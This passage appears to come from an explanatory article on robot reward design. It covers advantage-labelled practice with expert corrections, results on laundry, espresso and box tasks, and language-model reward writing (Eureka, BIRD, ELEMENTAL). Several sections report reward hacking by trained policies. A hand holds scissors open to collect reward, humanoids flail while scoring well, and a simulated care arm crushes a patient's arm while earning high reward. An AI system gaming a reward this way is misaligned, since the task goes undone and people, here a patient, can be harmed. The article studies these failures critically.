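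A second network, the value function, learns to predict the rest of the return from the camera images. For an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps still needed. The system then judges a short series of actions by its advantage:

advantage = rewards during the series + value afterwards − value before.

Suppose the network predicts that a shirt needs 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10. If the arm had crumpled the shirt and the prediction had risen to 150, the advantage would have been −60.

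The system labels each action by whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, then trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the images and the label. When the robot is running, the policy always receives the label for good actions. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them, which ordinary behavioural cloning can't do.

During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake, a method that resembles DAgger. The system always labels the expert's actions as good. Amin and colleagues warn that taking over is disruptive, that the quality of corrections varies, and that even experts can't use them to improve subtle things such as overall speed. The researchers use corrections to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own practice for the rest.

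### Laundry, coffee and boxes

The tests used a two-armed robot. The table compares the final policy with one trained on demonstrations of the task but without the practice and corrections.

| Task | Requirement for success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Success was already near its maximum, but the robot got faster |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | Successes per hour more than doubled |
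| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds without a serious mistake | Successes per hour more than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | Assembled and stacked within 600 seconds | Success rate and speed both rose |

Failures also fell by about half on the varied laundry and the espresso. Success rates reached 90 per cent or more on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, which is more persuasive than a short trial because unusual problems have more time to arise. But Amin and colleagues measured the gains in the same settings where the robots had practised, so robots in other settings may improve less.

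Practice on real robots also takes a lot of work. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts without help and 360 with an expert ready to take over. If every attempt lasted the full ten minutes, a round would take 160 robot-hours. People still had to label each attempt and reset the scene afterward.

A person can give a robot a sparse reward by looking at the result of each attempt and labelling it a success or a failure, so nobody has to write a formula for a well-folded shirt. But the robot improves only on what the labels cover, so someone still has to decide what counts as success. In one experiment, the researchers laid T-shirts out in a way that often made the earlier policy fold them incorrectly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time, without any corrections.

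### Letting a language model write the reward

Another option is to describe the task in words and have a language model write the reward function as code. The best-known early system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The model reads the task description and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one, and the system keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score. The model then receives a summary of how the value of each reward term changed during training and revises the code, and the cycle repeats.

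Using GPT-4, Eureka matched or beat human-written rewards on every task in one set and on 15 of 20 dexterity tasks in another. Most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. Beating a human-written reward is limited evidence that a reward is good, because many people failed at Booth and colleagues' toy task.

Language models also make some of the same mistakes as people. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, describe a model that rewarded a simulated hand for having a pair of scissors open. The hand kept the scissors slightly open and collected reward without finishing the task. In another task, two hands had to lift a pot, and the model added a reward for the pot's upward speed, which was so noisy that training collapsed. Yang and colleagues try to avoid the cycle of revisions. They first train many policies with different reward weights to learn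 which terms cause success, then give that information to the language model before it writes a reward for a new task. They report results that match those of repeated-revision methods.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

By 2026, Eureka had more than a dozen variations, each tested in its own way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that runs them under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. In one run of Eureka, where the task was to press a button with a robot arm, the model wrote eight reward functions that all ran without errors. The best trained a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst trained one that never succeeded. Eureka then kept the best function and asked the model to improve it.

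The BIRD team compared six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, divided into four groups. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and combines them instead of always revising the current best, had the top results on three of the four groups. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

The team also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

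- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by whether the policy succeeded at the task
- letting the model see its last four turns of work.

Providing the simulator's source code or tips on reward design brought no clear benefit. With 30 tests, one or two choices might stand out by chance, so this short list may include some that don't help. But when the team added a handful of simple choices to an existing method, the two new versions ranked first and second overall. One of them did not use the benchmark's scores during its search.

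In a separate analysis of four methods, the distance between the generated rewards and the benchmarks' own usually stayed the same or grew slightly over five rounds of revision, and it had almost no relation to how well the policies scored. A search can therefore find a reward that trains a policy well but describes the task differently from a human designer's reward. This is a good reason to judge such a reward by the behaviour it produces, if that behaviour can be judged reliably.

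### Nine humanoids and a patient's arm

To find out what the scores meant, two members of the BIRD team watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully each policy had completed its task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected a robot to do the task.

Sixty-seven of the clips showed humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl. Nine of these policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward target, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To check that this wasn't just a quirk of reinforcement learning, the team wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both got similar scores. The benchmark rewards things like an upright posture and forward speed, which a robot can evidently achieve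 without walking normally.

The most worrying case came from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks. A robot arm trained to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but, like the collision penalty in CARLA, they had too little effect on the total to help much. Assistax also has a separate score based on human preferences, on which this policy did poorly, but the searches didn't use it.

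Only two people rated the clips, and both were authors who knew the purpose of the study. The nine humanoid policies came from only two tasks. The ratings show that a high score doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour, but they aren't enough to estimate how often high-scoring behaviour is unacceptable. Across all the tasks, the raters thought the robot had largely completed its job in 75 clips, and 11 of those looked unnatural. An odd gait may also be harmless if the robot gets where it is going. The force on the patient's arm doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is a single example from a simulator.

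### Watching the video is not enough

Some methods replace the task score with a vision-language model, which judges from video frames whether the policy did the task. This leaves less for a person to specify but adds another source of error. The model's judgments were about as close to the benchmark as human raters' on low-scoring policies, but on high-scoring ones its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. Its judgments are therefore least reliable when they are needed to distinguish a good policy from a very good one. The model also scored some clips that didn't show the outcome, while people noticed the problem and had the clips remade.

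People also have trouble judging tasks from video. The raters' judgments of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores on simple arm tasks such as opening a drawer, but only 0.36 on the care tasks. The raters often gave the robot credit for reaching the patient and holding a plausible pose, because they couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place. Preference comparisons based on the same clips would have the same weakness.

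The two raters agreed much more about completion (a correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). Anyone adding a score for natural movement would therefore have to decide whose expectations it should reflect, a difficulty that also arises in driving.

### Showing the language model what you mean

A task description usually specifies what the robot should achieve but leaves out most of how it should do it, while a demonstration shows both. In *ELEMENTAL*, Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025) therefore give the language model pictures of a demonstration as well as a description and the simulator's code. The model receives one image of successive poses laid over each other for a running robot, and four frames showing the stages of the task for a robot arm.

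In Chen and colleagues' method, the language model writes only the reward's features, such as the distance from the gripper to a cabinet handle. Inverse reinforcement learning then sets the weights by comparing the demonstrations' feature totals with those of the current policy, much as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi routes. After training, the language model receives both sets of totals and revises the features. Chen and colleagues divide the work this way because they expect a language model to be good at recognising what matters in a task but poor at deciding how much each part should count.

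ELEMENTAL did better than Eureka on eight of nine simulated tasks when both used GPT-4o. The average improvement was 42.3 per cent, but this counts one task as a 100 per cent improvement because Eureka never produced working code for it. Without that task, the average is about 35 per cent. Newer models are less likely to write code that fails to run, so the gap might be smaller today.

ELEMENTAL also did better than Eureka on three altered versions of a task in which a four-legged robot runs. When the robot had to run backwards, for example, ELEMENTAL scored 9.30 and Eureka scored 5.62. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the published reward for the original task, which would help little once the task changed.

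The pictures mattered most when the task was hard to describe. Without them, the score for opening a cabinet fell from 0.36 to zero, while the running robot's score barely changed. But the extra steps are slow. A run averaged 168 minutes, compared with 68 for Eureka.

Chen and colleagues collected five demonstrations per task from policies they had already trained by reinforcement learning, so a working reward must have existed beforehand. The lack of human demonstrations is the main limitation for anyone hoping to teach a robot this way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on high-quality demonstrations, which a person controlling a seven-jointed arm with a keyboard might not be able to provide.

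### What people provide and what they can miss

| Method | What people provide | Mistakes that can go unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration, then comparisons | Features, one demonstration and about 15 choices | Outcomes with no feature, and differences that the clips don't show |
| Corrections and success labels | Many demonstrations, a label for every attempt, rescues and resets | Faults that the labels don't cover |
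| Language model with a task score | A description, a simulator and a score | Bad behaviour that scores well |
| Language model with a video judge | A description and a simulator | Anything the camera misses, and the judge's own errors |
| ELEMENTAL | A description, a simulator and good demonstrations | Outcomes with no feature, and faults in the demonstrations |

The methods that need the least human effort rely most on a simulator and an automatic judge. That tradeoff is reasonable for pressing a button, where success is easy to check, but not for scratching a patient's arm. Someone comparing two videos of the scratching robot might well prefer the one in which it pressed too hard, because the force isn't visible. The patient could label a failed attempt straight away, but nobody would want to put a patient through the first few hundred attempts to collect labels.

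A carer's demonstration, recorded with a force sensor, would show a comfortable range of pressure without anyone having to specify it in newtons, though someone would still have to think to record force.
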